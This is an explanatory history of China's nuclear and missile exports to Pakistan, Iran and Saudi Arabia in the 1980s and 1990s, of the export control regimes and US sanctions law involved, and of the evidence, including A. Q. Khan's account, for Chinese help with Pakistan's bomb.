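# China's nuclear and missile transfers to Pakistan and Iran, and its entry into export control regimes

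## How nuclear and missile exports are controlled, and why China began selling

According to *China* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, China supplied nuclear and missile technology to Pakistan and Iran in the 1980s and 1990s, and sold ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia. From 1984 onward it made a series of promises to limit such sales, many of them to the United States and several in return for relief from sanctions or access to American technology. Over the same years it joined most of the treaties and supplier groups that govern the trade. The briefing adds that American officials now hold that the Chinese government has ended its direct part in these transfers, but that companies and individuals based in China still supply weapons programmes, particularly those of Iran and North Korea.

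The main question in this history is whether China keeps its promises to control technology. Answering it requires knowing exactly what China promised, because export control rules differ a good deal in what they forbid and in whether anyone can enforce them. The question also matters for AI, because governments that want to limit the spread of advanced AI would need China to police its own firms, and its nuclear and missile exports are an obvious precedent.

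### The treaty and the supplier groups

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the only binding treaty among the rules relevant here. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other states are non-nuclear-weapon states, even if they have since built nuclear weapons. Pakistan never joined the treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but it still counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state for Chinese exporters.

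Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs text) bars a nuclear-weapon state from transferring a nuclear weapon to any recipient and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make one. Under Article III, which covers ordinary nuclear trade, a supplier may export nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing or using it, only if the material comes under safeguards.

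Safeguards are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors audit an operator's records and visit the site. They can report suspected diversion, but they do not guard the material, and a state can hide a second programme from them. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996) notes that Iraq did this before the 1991 Gulf War.

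Article III requires safeguards on what the supplier sends, but not on the rest of the buyer's nuclear activities. A state can therefore run an imported reactor under inspection and make bomb material in an uninspected plant elsewhere. Most dual-use items, meaning goods, technology or services with both civilian and weapons uses, are not covered either, because they are not specially designed for nuclear work. China did not accede to the treaty until March 1992. Before then, its main formal tie was membership of the IAEA, which it joined in January 1984 and which required little of it. The CIA's *China* (1985), a declassified memorandum, explained that the IAEA's statute requires safeguards only on projects the IAEA sponsors. On all other sales, China and its customer could set their own terms.

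Supplier governments formed groups to fill in what the treaty left vague. One of these, the Zangger Committee, lists the nuclear exports covered by Article III. This is called a "trigger list" because selling anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards on the facility or material supplied. The committee's guidelines date from 1974 and apply to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT.

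The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) sets stricter conditions than the Zangger Committee. Its original guidelines of 1978 applied to sales to all non-nuclear-weapon states. They added standards for the physical protection of nuclear materials and facilities, and special procedures for selling sensitive plants and technology that a buyer could use for weapons. By the mid-1990s, NSG members also controlled dual-use items and required full-scope safeguards, meaning safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities and not only the one being supplied. Because Pakistan has never accepted inspection of its weapons plants, this requirement bars NSG members from selling it even a safeguarded reactor, which the Zangger Committee's rules allow.

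The NPT does not cover missiles. In April 1987, the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to restrict exports of missiles able to carry a nuclear warhead, which they defined as missiles that could carry a 500 kg payload at least 300 km.

Category I of the regime's control list covers complete missiles of that size and their main subsystems, and members apply a strong presumption against exporting them. Category II covers less sensitive components and dual-use items, which members promise to export with restraint and to judge case by case. In 1993 members extended the guidelines to missiles meant for chemical and biological weapons.

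All of these groups work by consensus, so one member can block a new rule or a new applicant. Their founders wanted to coordinate national export licensing so that a buyer refused by one country could not simply go to another. The groups have no legal authority, and their guidelines bind a company only once its own government writes them into law. The MTCR also has no inspectors. A country outside a group can unilaterally promise to follow its guidelines, which is called adherence, but no treaty backs the promise. China joined the Zangger Committee in October 1997 and the NSG in 2004. It applied to the MTCR in 2004 and has never been admitted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*.

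### How US sanctions work

Since the groups cannot punish anybody, the US Congress wrote penalties into American law. The procedure starts with a sanctions determination, a formal finding that a transfer took place and meets the terms of a statute. For missiles, the president must find that a foreign person "knowingly" traded in items on the MTCR list and that the trade contributed to missiles in a country outside the regime. The penalty then follows from the category of the goods:

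- For Category II items, the offender loses US government contracts and export licences for missile equipment and technology for two years.
- For Category I items, it loses all US government contracts and all licences for arms and controlled dual-use goods, for at least two years. If the transfer contributed substantially to a missile programme, the United States also bans imports of the offender's products.

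The president can waive either penalty by declaring the waiver "essential" to national security. Washington can therefore offer a waiver in negotiations, which gives a foreign government a reason to bargain even after a finding. The statute also exempts "MTCR adherents", but defines them narrowly as members of the regime and countries that control missile exports under an international understanding with the United States. In 1996 the Congressional Research Service judged that China's unilateral pledges did not make it an adherent.

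The main statutes are these:

- **Arms Export Control Act and Export Administration Act:** since November 1990, both have carried the missile penalties just described.
- **Helms amendment:** for non-market economies such as China's, it extends missile sanctions from the offending firm to related government activities, including electronics, space systems and military aircraft.
- **Iran-Iraq Arms Nonproliferation Act (1992):** it penalises countries that knowingly help either state acquire advanced conventional weapons and, since 1996, nuclear, chemical or biological ones.
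- **Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act (1994):** it penalises a country that transfers bomb designs or components to a non-nuclear-weapon state, knowing their purpose.
- **Export-Import Bank Act:** it cuts off the bank's financing for a country that has "willfully aided or abetted" such a state in getting a bomb.

Words like "knowingly" and "willfully" give an administration considerable discretion, as does the choice of target. Most US notices name a "Chinese entity" (a company, institute or person in China, state-owned or private) without blaming the Chinese government.

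### Why China sold

Under Mao Zedong, China mostly gave weapons away, sending small arms to communist governments and revolutionary movements (Medeiros and Gill, 2000, *Chinese Arms Exports*). The State Department later told Congress that China did not oppose the emergence of new nuclear states in the 1960s and 1970s, but China did not sell nuclear materials commercially at the time.

That changed in late 1979, according to *Chinese Policy and Practices Regarding Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, a top-secret US intelligence estimate of January 1983 listed in the Wilson Center's archive. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, American analysts wrote that Chinese leaders realised in 1979 that they could not pay for their modernisation programme without more export income. The State Council, China's cabinet, therefore told its ministries to start selling surpluses. From 1981,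 China exported nuclear material without safeguards, "mainly to earn hard currency". The CIA memorandum of 1985 gave the same main motive and added the hope that taking part in the nuclear trade would bring access to Western nuclear technology.

This is an American reading of a Chinese decision, but China's choice of customers fits it. In the summer of 1984 China was secretly shipping sensitive nuclear material to India, according to *Bombs from Beijing*, a 1991 study by the Wisconsin Project, which tracks weapons exports. India was Pakistan's chief rival and had fought a war with China in 1962, so the shipments seem more like a ministry selling its stock than part of a strategic plan. However, Burr (2013) notes in *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* that US intelligence saw Pakistan as possibly a special case, based on an alliance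 that went back to 1963.

The 1984 sales also came after China had joined the IAEA and while it was giving assurances about peaceful use. The CIA thought the unsafeguarded deliveries it knew of from that year were probably made under contracts signed before China joined. Exempting a deal from a new rule because it predates the rule is called grandfathering, and China later used this defence repeatedly.

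Conventional arms brought in far more money. China earned about $8 billion in the 1980s by supplying both sides of the Iran-Iraq War, and its share of arms exports to the developing world rose from 1.8 percent in the 1970s to nearly 8 percent by 1990. Medeiros and Gill call China a "supplier of last resort" for governments that others would not arm and for weapons, including ballistic missiles, that others would not sell.

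The sellers were state corporations. Poly Technologies belonged to the army's General Staff and sold the army's excess stock. China Precision Machinery Import and Export Corporation marketed missiles for the aerospace industry, which was losing orders at home and developed new models for export. The Congressional Research Service reported in 1996 that many arms merchants were relatives of top leaders and grew rich on the trade. Some analysts believed that the officials who ran the trade did not answer to the Foreign Ministry, which negotiated with Washington. If so, the diplomats were promising restraint they could not enforce. Other analysts pointed out that China had no private defence firms and that its government effectively suppressed whatever it wanted to, and concluded that top leaders must have approved the most sensitive sales. A broken promise could therefore mean either that the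 government lacked control over the sellers or that its leaders had approved the sale, and the explanation may differ from case to case.

Beijing also objected to the rules themselves. It had long criticized the NPT as discriminating against developing countries. To Beijing, the supplier groups looked like a cartel in which established exporters had set the terms among themselves and then expected a newcomer to give up its sales. China complained that nobody had invited it to help found the MTCR. In 1991 Foreign Minister Qian Qichen said that China should not have to take on obligations under "an agreement reached among some other countries" (Medeiros 2002, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*). A declassified Defense Intelligence Agency assessment listed arms sales "free of outside controls" among Beijing's priorities.

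Chinese officials also argued that strike aircraft were as destabilising as missiles, yet the MTCR did not restrict aircraft, a major American export. The United States replied that many countries had defences against aircraft but almost none had defences against missiles, so a country's missiles gave its neighbours more reason to strike first. That is a fair point about missiles, but it does not answer the complaint about who wrote the rules.

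### The Saudi missile sale

The sale of CSS-2 missiles to Saudi Arabia shows that profit and diplomacy could both favor a sale. The Saudis had asked Washington for more F-15 fighters and short-range missiles, but Congress had refused. In 1986 Prince Bandar, the Saudi ambassador to the United States, secretly approached his Chinese counterpart. Poly Technologies negotiated the contract, and in 1987 China sold an estimated 36 missiles for about $3 to 3.5 billion. The missiles could reach at least 2,500 km, more than eight times the MTCR's range threshold.

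The sale was a very good deal for the army, which was already replacing this model with a newer one and so was selling missiles due for retirement. If the price covered only the missiles, each sold for more than $80 million. China's entire arms exports in 1990 were worth about $2 billion. The diplomatic reward was recognition by Saudi Arabia, which switched its formal relations from Taiwan to Beijing in July 1990.

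Accounts of the decision differ. The scholars John Lewis, Hua Di and Xue Litai wrote in 1991 that the Foreign Ministry opposed the sale until Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, settled the matter by pointing to the profit. Medeiros prefers the account of Lu Ning, a former Foreign Ministry official. In Lu's version, the ministry backed the deal from the start because of the Taiwan question, and Zhao Ziyang, the Communist Party's general secretary, approved it personally. Lu was closer to the ministry, which is a reason both to trust his account and to treat it with some caution. In both accounts, approval came from China's top leadership, so the sale was not the work of a firm acting on its own.

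China's missile sale to Saudi Arabia broke no treaty, and China had not yet made any pledge about missile exports. American officials, who discovered the sale in March 1988, worried because China had designed the missile for nuclear warheads and it was too inaccurate to make much sense with conventional ones. China and Saudi Arabia both said the missiles sold had been modified to carry only conventional warheads. Washington sought a promise about future sales rather than the return of the missiles. In September 1988, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci returned from Beijing and said Deng Xiaoping had privately assured him that China would sell no more intermediate-range missiles to the Middle East. In return, the Reagan administration agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites.

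Chinese officials never published the assurance, and Carlucci had not established what "intermediate-range" meant. On a narrow reading, China seems to have kept the promise at first. By 1996 the US government had not determined that China had sold complete missiles to anyone since the Saudi deal. But it was unclear whether the promise covered the shorter-range missiles that Chinese firms were by then offering to Syria and Pakistan.

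### What the evidence is worth

Most of the public evidence on Chinese transfers comes from the United States, and its strength varies greatly. Sanctions determinations are the firmest evidence because they formally commit the government to a finding, but the notices can give very little detail. In September 2024, the United States accused three China-based entities and a Chinese individual of "ballistic missile proliferation activities" without saying what the activities were. The lack of a determination proves little, since an administration that wants to avoid imposing penalties has a reason not to reach one.

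Leaks to newspapers fill many of the gaps. They often contain real intelligence, such as sightings of missile launchers, but readers rarely see the underlying material, and the officials who leak it may be trying to win an argument about policy. Declassified files are better because they were written for use inside government, but large parts are blacked out and their judgements could be wrong. In 1982 US intelligence projected that Pakistan could have five to ten uranium bombs by the end of 1986, and as many again from plutonium; Burr puts the real figure at barely one in 1987. The CIA described its information on China's nuclear exports as "fragmentary and often contradictory". The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes government records, has called the extent of official Chinese help to Pakistan's weapons programme "conjectural".

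Chinese denials deserve the least weight. When a senior American diplomat showed Foreign Minister Wu Xueqian satellite photographs of Silkworm anti-ship missiles being loaded at a Chinese port and unloaded in Iran, Wu still denied supplying them. Yet in April 1988 he openly confirmed the sale to Saudi Arabia. China had declared strict neutrality in the Iran-Iraq War, so it could hardly admit to arming Iran, but it was willing to defend the Saudi deal.

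## Chinese help with Pakistan's first nuclear weapons, 1976 to 1992

China made most of its early nuclear exports because it needed hard currency, but that need does not explain its help to Pakistan. According to A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, China gave Pakistan weapons-grade uranium and a tested bomb design around 1982 and received enrichment technology in return. China has always denied helping any country to build nuclear weapons. The evidence that it supplied the design is now strong, and the evidence that it supplied the uranium is fairly good. Neither transfer broke a treaty that bound China at the time.

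### The rivalry with India and the first contacts

China fought a war with India in 1962, and Pakistan fought one in 1965. When the United States stopped selling arms to India and Pakistan because of the 1965 war, China became Pakistan's main supplier, according to the National Security Archive (2004), which published declassified US documents on China's relationship with Pakistan. Pakistan had American technology to offer China. In December 1968, State Department analysts reported that Pakistan's military had apparently let the Chinese examine American F-104 fighters, in breach of an agreement with the Pentagon. China was also giving Pakistan large interest-free loans at the time.

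The State Department's intelligence bureau had wondered since the 1960s whether China would help Pakistan get a bomb. It thought China had few resources to spare and seemed "cautious and indecisive" on the question, according to Deccan Chronicle's *CIA in 1970s knew about Sino-Pak nuclear cooperation*, a news report on documents released in 2016.

After Pakistan lost another war to India in 1971, its president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. In the intelligence estimate of January 1983, which the CIA partly released in 2013, American analysts wrote that China gave "verbal consent" in 1974 to help Pakistan develop a "nuclear blast" capability. Burr recounts that they also described China's "hedged and conditional commitment" in 1976 to provide weapons technology.

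The earliest practical help in the declassified cables looks modest. In July 1977, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote that China was starting to offer fuel services and technical assistance for Pakistan's nuclear power plant at Karachi. The National Security Archive lists this as aid to "nuclear-weapons related projects". That seems too strong for work on a power reactor, although the Archive notes that the reactor's fuel would later be a source of plutonium. Vance thought the offer made it important for the United States to share its worries about proliferation with China.

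American officials expected Pakistan to use plutonium for a bomb, so they watched for that and missed the more important route, uranium enrichment. Khan had worked for a centrifuge company in the Netherlands and had stolen its designs. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. Washington discovered only in 1978 that Pakistan was building a centrifuge plant, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). China already had nuclear weapons, but Khan described its enrichment programme as lagging, so Pakistan, a much poorer country, had a technology that China wanted.

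### Khan's account of the exchange

Khan's story reached the public through Simon Henderson, a former *Financial Times* journalist who had once hoped to write his biography. Henderson published excerpts in London's *Sunday Times* in September 2009. He then gave copies of Khan's papers to R. Jeffrey Smith and Joby Warrick of the *Washington Post*, whose article of 13 November 2009 appears in full in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009). The papers included an account Khan sent to his wife in late 2003, an 11-page narrative he wrote for Pakistani intelligence after his detention in January 2004, and a five-page summary of the dealings with China.

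According to Khan, Mao Zedong and Bhutto agreed the terms in mid-1976. Khan and two other Pakistani officials worked out the details that September, while in Beijing for Mao's funeral. Over several days he briefed three senior Chinese weapons officials on what European centrifuges could do for China. Chinese experts then came regularly to his laboratory to learn the technology, and Pakistani teams went to Hanzhong in central China to help build a centrifuge plant. Khan wrote that Pakistan sent 135 planeloads of equipment.

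In return, China supplied 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, because Khan's colleagues were having trouble making it themselves. Khan said this allowed his laboratory to start producing bomb-grade uranium in 1982.

In 1982 General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto, was worried that India or Israel would attack Pakistan's nuclear sites. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor the year before. Zia sent Khan and a Pakistani general to Beijing to ask to borrow enough bomb-grade uranium for a few weapons, and Deng Xiaoping approved the loan. Khan's party flew to Urumqi in western China, where the Chinese military packed the cargo, and took home 50 kg of uranium, enough for two bombs. Khan wrote that China also provided drawings of a nuclear weapon. The design was simple, and China had already tested it.

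Pakistan kept the uranium in storage until 1985. By then, Khan wrote, his laboratory had made a few bombs with its own material, so he got Zia's permission to ask whether China wanted its uranium back. After a few days the Chinese replied that Pakistan should consider the loan a gift, in gratitude for its help. The laboratory promptly used the uranium for two more weapons.

### Why Khan told it

Khan was under house arrest when the *Post* published his account, and Pakistan's government said he had sold nuclear secrets abroad without authorization. In *Leaks and Motives of AQ Khan* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis called him "a perp, trying to save his own skin". Lewis argued that Khan wanted to prove that senior officials had approved everything he did and that he had acted in the national interest.

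Henderson's role in the story is also open to question. Albright and Brannan wrote in *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan* that he had played down Khan's tales since the early 1990s to keep Khan's confidence. They were criticizing a later *Post* article, from March 2010, about Khan's claim that Pakistan had promised finished bombs to Iran. Part of that article conflicted with the IAEA's findings, and Khan called it a "pack of lies", although it relied largely on a statement he had written. He seems to have stood by the China story, since Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon research* linked to a report that he had affirmed its accuracy.

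Khan's motives make some parts of his account more doubtful than others. He benefited from attributing each decision to Mao, Bhutto, Deng or Zia, and from crediting China's generosity to his own centrifuges. His claim to have built several bombs by 1985 also looks like boasting, since Burr's estimate is barely one weapon in 1987. But he had less to gain by inventing the deliveries, particularly in a narrative for Pakistani intelligence officers who could check it. Smith and Warrick confirmed that the papers were authentic and corroborated much of their content through interviews in Pakistan and elsewhere.

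### Evidence for the bomb design

American intelligence had evidence of the design transfer more than twenty years before Khan wrote about it. A CIA note of 4 June 1982, *State/INR Request for Update of Pak SNIE*, mentioned new evidence of a "significant" Chinese role in Pakistan's weapon design. The evidence apparently came from British intelligence, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. That October, President Reagan's envoy Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, showed Zia drawings of Chinese-influenced weapon designs that US intelligence had obtained. Zia denied that Pakistan was doing any weapons work.

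By January 1983 the intelligence agencies thought China might have supplied Pakistan with a "fairly comprehensive package of proven nuclear weapon design information". State Department analysts wrote in a secret briefing paper of 22 June 1983 that "we have concluded that China has provided assistance" to Pakistan's effort to develop a nuclear weapon capability, a passage later quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. According to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed*, they were confident that the two countries had cooperated on producing bomb material and added "possibly also nuclear weapon design". They did not know whether the cooperation was continuing.

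In 1991 the Wisconsin Project reported, without the qualifier "possibly", that China had given Pakistan the complete design of a tested weapon. Citing US officials with first-hand knowledge, it said American intelligence had discovered this in 1983. The officials may have been drawing on evidence that arrived after June 1983, or may have spoken to a researcher with more certainty than analysts had expressed in writing.

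Documentary proof came from Libya. After Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, American and British intelligence found Chinese-language material among the weapon design documents that Pakistan had supplied. The National Security Archive wrote that no earlier evidence had conclusively linked China with Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The documents' exact contents remained secret. The find makes it very hard to deny that Chinese design information reached Pakistan, but it does not establish when the papers left China or who approved their release. It also showed that a country receiving a bomb design can pass it on, a risk that China may not have considered in 1982.

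China's Foreign Ministry announced an investigation, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show That, For Over Fifteen Years, Beijing Rebuffed U.S. Queries* (2004). Burr predicted at the time that Beijing would probably keep its decisions on Pakistan secret. When the *Post* asked about Khan's claims in 2009, the ministry would not discuss them. It said that China, an NPT member since 1992, strictly observed its duty to prevent proliferation, but this did not address events in 1982, a decade before China joined. Pakistan's foreign office called the *Post*'s article "baseless".

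### Evidence for the uranium

There is less evidence for the uranium transfer. Fred McGoldrick, a senior State Department nonproliferation official under Reagan and Clinton, told Smith and Warrick that the United States learned of both the design and the uranium in the 1980s. "We did confront them, and they denied it," he said. Other officials told Smith and Warrick that particles on nuclear-related materials from Pakistan had characteristic "signatures" of the Chinese bomb programme. The claim did not originate with Khan's papers, since the Congressional Research Service had written in 1996 that China reportedly gave Pakistan enough weapons-grade uranium for two weapons.

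The transfer seems very likely, but the public evidence does not prove it. That evidence is mostly officials' recollections, and the *Post*'s sources described the particle analysis without releasing it. The 1983 State Department paper describes cooperation in producing bomb material, which is different from supplying it ready-made. If the transfer happened, it may be unique, as Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists knew of no other case in which a nuclear-weapon state had given highly enriched uranium to a non-nuclear country for military use.

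American officials may also have counted as Chinese aid some of the help that Pakistan gave China in exchange. The Congressional Research Service reported that Chinese scientists had been seen at Kahuta, the site of Pakistan's enrichment plant, and that the Reagan administration had convincing evidence that China was helping to run it. In Khan's version, the Chinese were there to learn. Burr thinks the 1983 estimate's reference to Chinese "involvement" in Pakistani enrichment probably concerns centrifuge technology that Pakistan was sharing with China. If Khan is right about the hexafluoride, however, China did help Pakistan with enrichment.

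### What the newer declassifications changed

When the National Security Archive published its first collection in 2004, the US government had not declassified a single intelligence report on Chinese nuclear aid to Pakistan. The CIA first disclosed some of its own information in the 2013 release, which extended the known history back from 1976 to 1974 and supported Khan's claim of a commitment in 1976. Khan could not have copied this claim from the intelligence estimate, which was still top secret when he wrote. However, analysts called the commitment "hedged and conditional", so Mao and Bhutto may have agreed to less than Khan claimed.

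The documents released so far suggest that American officials suspected Chinese help in 1979 and had serious evidence of it by mid-1982. CIA analysts wrote in *A Review of the Evidence of Chinese Involvement* (1979) that the "precise nature and extent of this cooperation is uncertain", and according to the archivists' summary, officials had no hard evidence. Three months earlier, a senior arms control official had told a presidential advisory committee that he did not believe China was doing anything to help Pakistan's weapons programme. The CIA's assessment was much less certain than the Deccan Chronicle's report that the agency knew by the late 1970s that China had given Pakistan weapon design information. Censors have blacked out most of the 1979 evidence, so these dates could change.

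### The alleged test of 1990

Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary and weapons designer, and Danny Stillman, a former head of intelligence at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, alleged in their 2009 book *The Nuclear Express* that China tested a nuclear device for Pakistan at its own test site in May 1990. Stillman had toured Chinese weapons laboratories, but neither China nor Pakistan has confirmed the test.

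Similar rumours had circulated before the alleged 1990 event. In December 1985 the US Defense Intelligence Agency sent a cable titled *Pakistan-China: Nuclear Weapons Production and Testing*. A source had claimed that Pakistan, with Chinese assistance, had "produced an atomic weapon in early October", and the agency was trying to confirm it. The cable concerns a different event five years earlier, so it does not corroborate the claim about 1990, which remains an allegation by two well-placed authors.

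### American questions and Chinese answers

Before 1982, American officials approached the subject of Chinese nuclear help for Pakistan indirectly. When Defense Secretary Harold Brown met Deng Xiaoping in January 1980, Deng said that China opposed Pakistan's nuclear programme but advised the Americans to "not mention" it in their talks with Pakistan. Secretary of State Alexander Haig's briefing paper for Beijing in June 1981 covered Chinese sales of unsafeguarded uranium and heavy water to Argentina and South Africa. It also discussed the political damage a Pakistani nuclear test would do, but did not directly mention Chinese help for Pakistan.

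By late 1982 US officials were asking China directly whether it was helping Pakistan to build a nuclear bomb. On 17 December Arthur Hummel, the US ambassador in Beijing, reported that the Chinese were saying privately that they had not helped any country to develop nuclear weapons and would not do so. But they had "refused to give us an unequivocal answer" about Pakistan, which cast doubt on their general denial.

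In a cable the next day, Hummel's embassy did not recommend punishment. It noted that China planned to build nuclear power stations and that American companies such as Westinghouse were competing for contracts worth billions of dollars, and it argued that nuclear cooperation would give Washington more influence over Chinese exports. President Reagan agreed. His decision of 18 January, *Peaceful Nuclear Cooperation with China* (1983), approved such cooperation "on the basis of adequate nonproliferation assurances". The intelligence estimate that described a possible package of bomb designs is dated two days later. Formal talks began in July, the month after State Department analysts concluded that China had helped Pakistan.

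The US and Chinese governments arranged the assurance in advance. In January 1984 Assistant Secretary of State Paul Wolfowitz, treating the assistance as fact, wrote that a public Chinese statement would "resolve the concern which arose from past Chinese assistance to Pakistan". Premier Zhao Ziyang then delivered the statement in a toast at the White House. He said that China did "not engage in nuclear proliferation" and did not "help other countries develop nuclear weapons".

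The US embassy in Beijing welcomed Zhao's statement as a promise about what China "will" do, but a reader of its cable noted in the margin that Zhao had used only the present tense. When American diplomats asked, the Chinese agreed in private that the statement also covered the future, but the Reagan administration never got that in writing. It also had to ask whether the two sides meant the same thing by "assist". In return, China moved closer to buying American reactors through a cooperation agreement that the two countries signed in 1985, though Congress then held it up.

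If Khan's account is right, China broke this promise the following year by telling Pakistan to keep the uranium. According to the Congressional Research Service, West German officials also said that in 1986 China sold Pakistan tritium, which can increase the power of a nuclear weapon. Neither report is a government finding. In September 1986, China and Pakistan signed a civilian nuclear agreement. Chinese officials told the Americans that it would dispel "irresponsible rumors".

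In February 1989 the State Department advised President George H. W. Bush to raise with China's president, Yang Shangkun, reports "over a number of years" of Chinese assistance to Pakistan's weapons programme. It is not known whether he did. On 30 May the embassy reported that a Chinese diplomat had denied the assistance outright and said that China had required safeguards from every nuclear customer since joining the IAEA. The CIA had recorded unsafeguarded Chinese deliveries in 1984, after China joined, though these were probably made under older contracts.

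Chinese officials were more open about their sympathies. In April 1991 the embassy reported that they saw Pakistan's nuclear programme as basically "defensive" and a "check" on Indian "hegemonism". At an arms control conference that China hosted in November 1992, some Chinese participants argued that nuclear weapons had kept the Americans and Soviets from fighting each other directly, and that rivals such as India and Pakistan deserved the same chance. This was a minority opinion, but the National Security Archive suggests that officials who had supported the aid may have held a similar view.

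### Why Washington did not press harder

President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan in the spring of 1979 because of its enrichment plant. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States began sending aid to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. In January 1980 Brown told Deng that Washington would now set the nuclear issue "aside for the time being". The Reagan administration later offered Pakistan a large aid package and F-16 fighters.

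Reagan's officials knew that Zia was lying to them. In November 1982 Secretary of State George Shultz told the president of "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances", but he wanted to do no more than warn him. In 1986 Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed making Zia choose between American aid and enrichment, but the administration did not adopt the idea. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes a similar argument over whether to enforce the "red lines" that Reagan had set for Pakistan.

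From 1985, American law allowed most aid to Pakistan to continue only if the president certified each year that the country did not have a nuclear device. This gave the administration a strong reason to stay quiet about China too, because publicly accusing China of supplying bomb material and a design would have drawn attention to what Pakistan was doing with them and could have ended the aid. This reasoning does not appear explicitly in the cables, but the Wilson Center documents show officials repeatedly trying to avoid public controversy over Pakistan's programme.

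Washington also valued China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and as a market for reactors. McGoldrick gave the *Post* a diplomatic reason for the silence, saying that public accusations do not work "if you want them to change their behavior".

The end of the Afghan war is a partial test of these explanations. Soviet troops left in 1989, and in 1990 Bush refused to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, which suspended military and economic aid. By contrast, according to Smith and Warrick, the United States never publicly confronted China over the uranium or sought direct sanctions against it. The war therefore explains the leniency towards Pakistan better than the leniency towards China. By 1990 the main transfers were several years old, and Washington was trying to bring China into the NPT, which probably made it less willing to confront China publicly.

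### Which transfers broke a legal duty

If China sent the hexafluoride, the weapons-grade uranium and the bomb design when Khan says it did, it broke no treaty by doing so. It did not join the NPT until March 1992, its IAEA membership did not prohibit such sales, and it belonged to none of the supplier groups. Khan made the same argument in his own defence, noting that neither country had signed the NPT, and he called Western protests hypocritical because Britain, Israel and South Africa had also received foreign help with nuclear weapons.

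Because China stayed outside the NPT, it remained free to supply the weapons-grade uranium, the design and the hexafluoride. For a member, sending the first two would plainly have violated Article I, and sending the hexafluoride without safeguards would have violated Article III.

Zhao's assurance was politically but not legally binding, and it came after the main deliveries. Congress had made the sale of American reactors to China conditional on a presidential certification of China's nonproliferation record, and because of doubts about China's conduct, no president felt able to give one until 1997.

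After China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, any further help with Pakistan's weapons would have violated Article I. American officials suspected such help but did not establish it. A State Department briefing paper from about December 1992 refers to China's "continuing activities with Pakistan's nuclear weapons programs". In February 1993 CIA director James Woolsey testified that China had "probably" given weapons-related help before joining the treaty, and that it was unclear whether it had since broken off contact with people in the weapons programme. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote in its annual report for 1995 that China "may have continued to assist" Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear work. None of these statements identifies a particular item. The safeguarded power reactor that China agreed to sell Pakistan in December 1991 was legal under the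 treaty. The case for a violation is much stronger for the ring magnets that a Chinese state company reportedly began delivering to Khan's laboratory in December 1994.

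## M-11 missiles for Pakistan and three rounds of US sanctions, 1988 to 2001

In June 1991, August 1993 and September 2001, the United States imposed sanctions over missiles that could carry Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but it never sanctioned China over the uranium and bomb design that reached Pakistan in the 1980s. After each of the first two rounds, China made a pledge and Washington waived the penalties. In November 2000, Washington announced a more serious finding and waived the penalties the same day in return for another pledge. China appears to have stopped selling Pakistan complete missiles during these years, but Chinese firms kept helping Pakistan make its own.

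### The missile and the contract

The M-11 is a short-range ballistic missile fired from the vehicle that carries it. China revealed it in 1988 and built it mainly for export, according to *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994). The *Washington Post* reported in 1991 that US intelligence believed Pakistan and Syria were helping pay for China's new export missiles, and that officers from both countries had visited the test sites.

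Pakistan signed a contract for M-11 missiles, launchers and supporting equipment in 1988, according to a leak to the *Washington Times* that the Congressional Research Service summarised in 1996. The seller was China Precision Machinery Import and Export Corporation, the Chinese aerospace industry's missile exporter. Pakistan reportedly paid $83 million in late 1992, when a shipment arrived, and agreed in August 1994 to pay another $15 million. The leak did not give the full price. Both governments have denied that China transferred any M-11s. If the 1988 date is right, Pakistan ordered the missiles three years before China first promised to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

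### The first round, 1991 to 1992

In April 1991 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had spotted M-11 launchers in Pakistan. China might also have delivered dummy missiles for practice launches. President George H. W. Bush responded on 30 April by refusing to license American parts for a Chinese satellite. On 27 May he renewed China's normal trading status for another year and announced missile sanctions.

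The sanctions took effect in June and named two state companies, China Precision Machinery and China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which sold launches on Chinese rockets. Washington stopped licensing missile technology, high-speed computers that could help with missile testing, and American satellites for launch in China. It had determined that China transferred Category II items, which are components and technology, rather than complete missiles.

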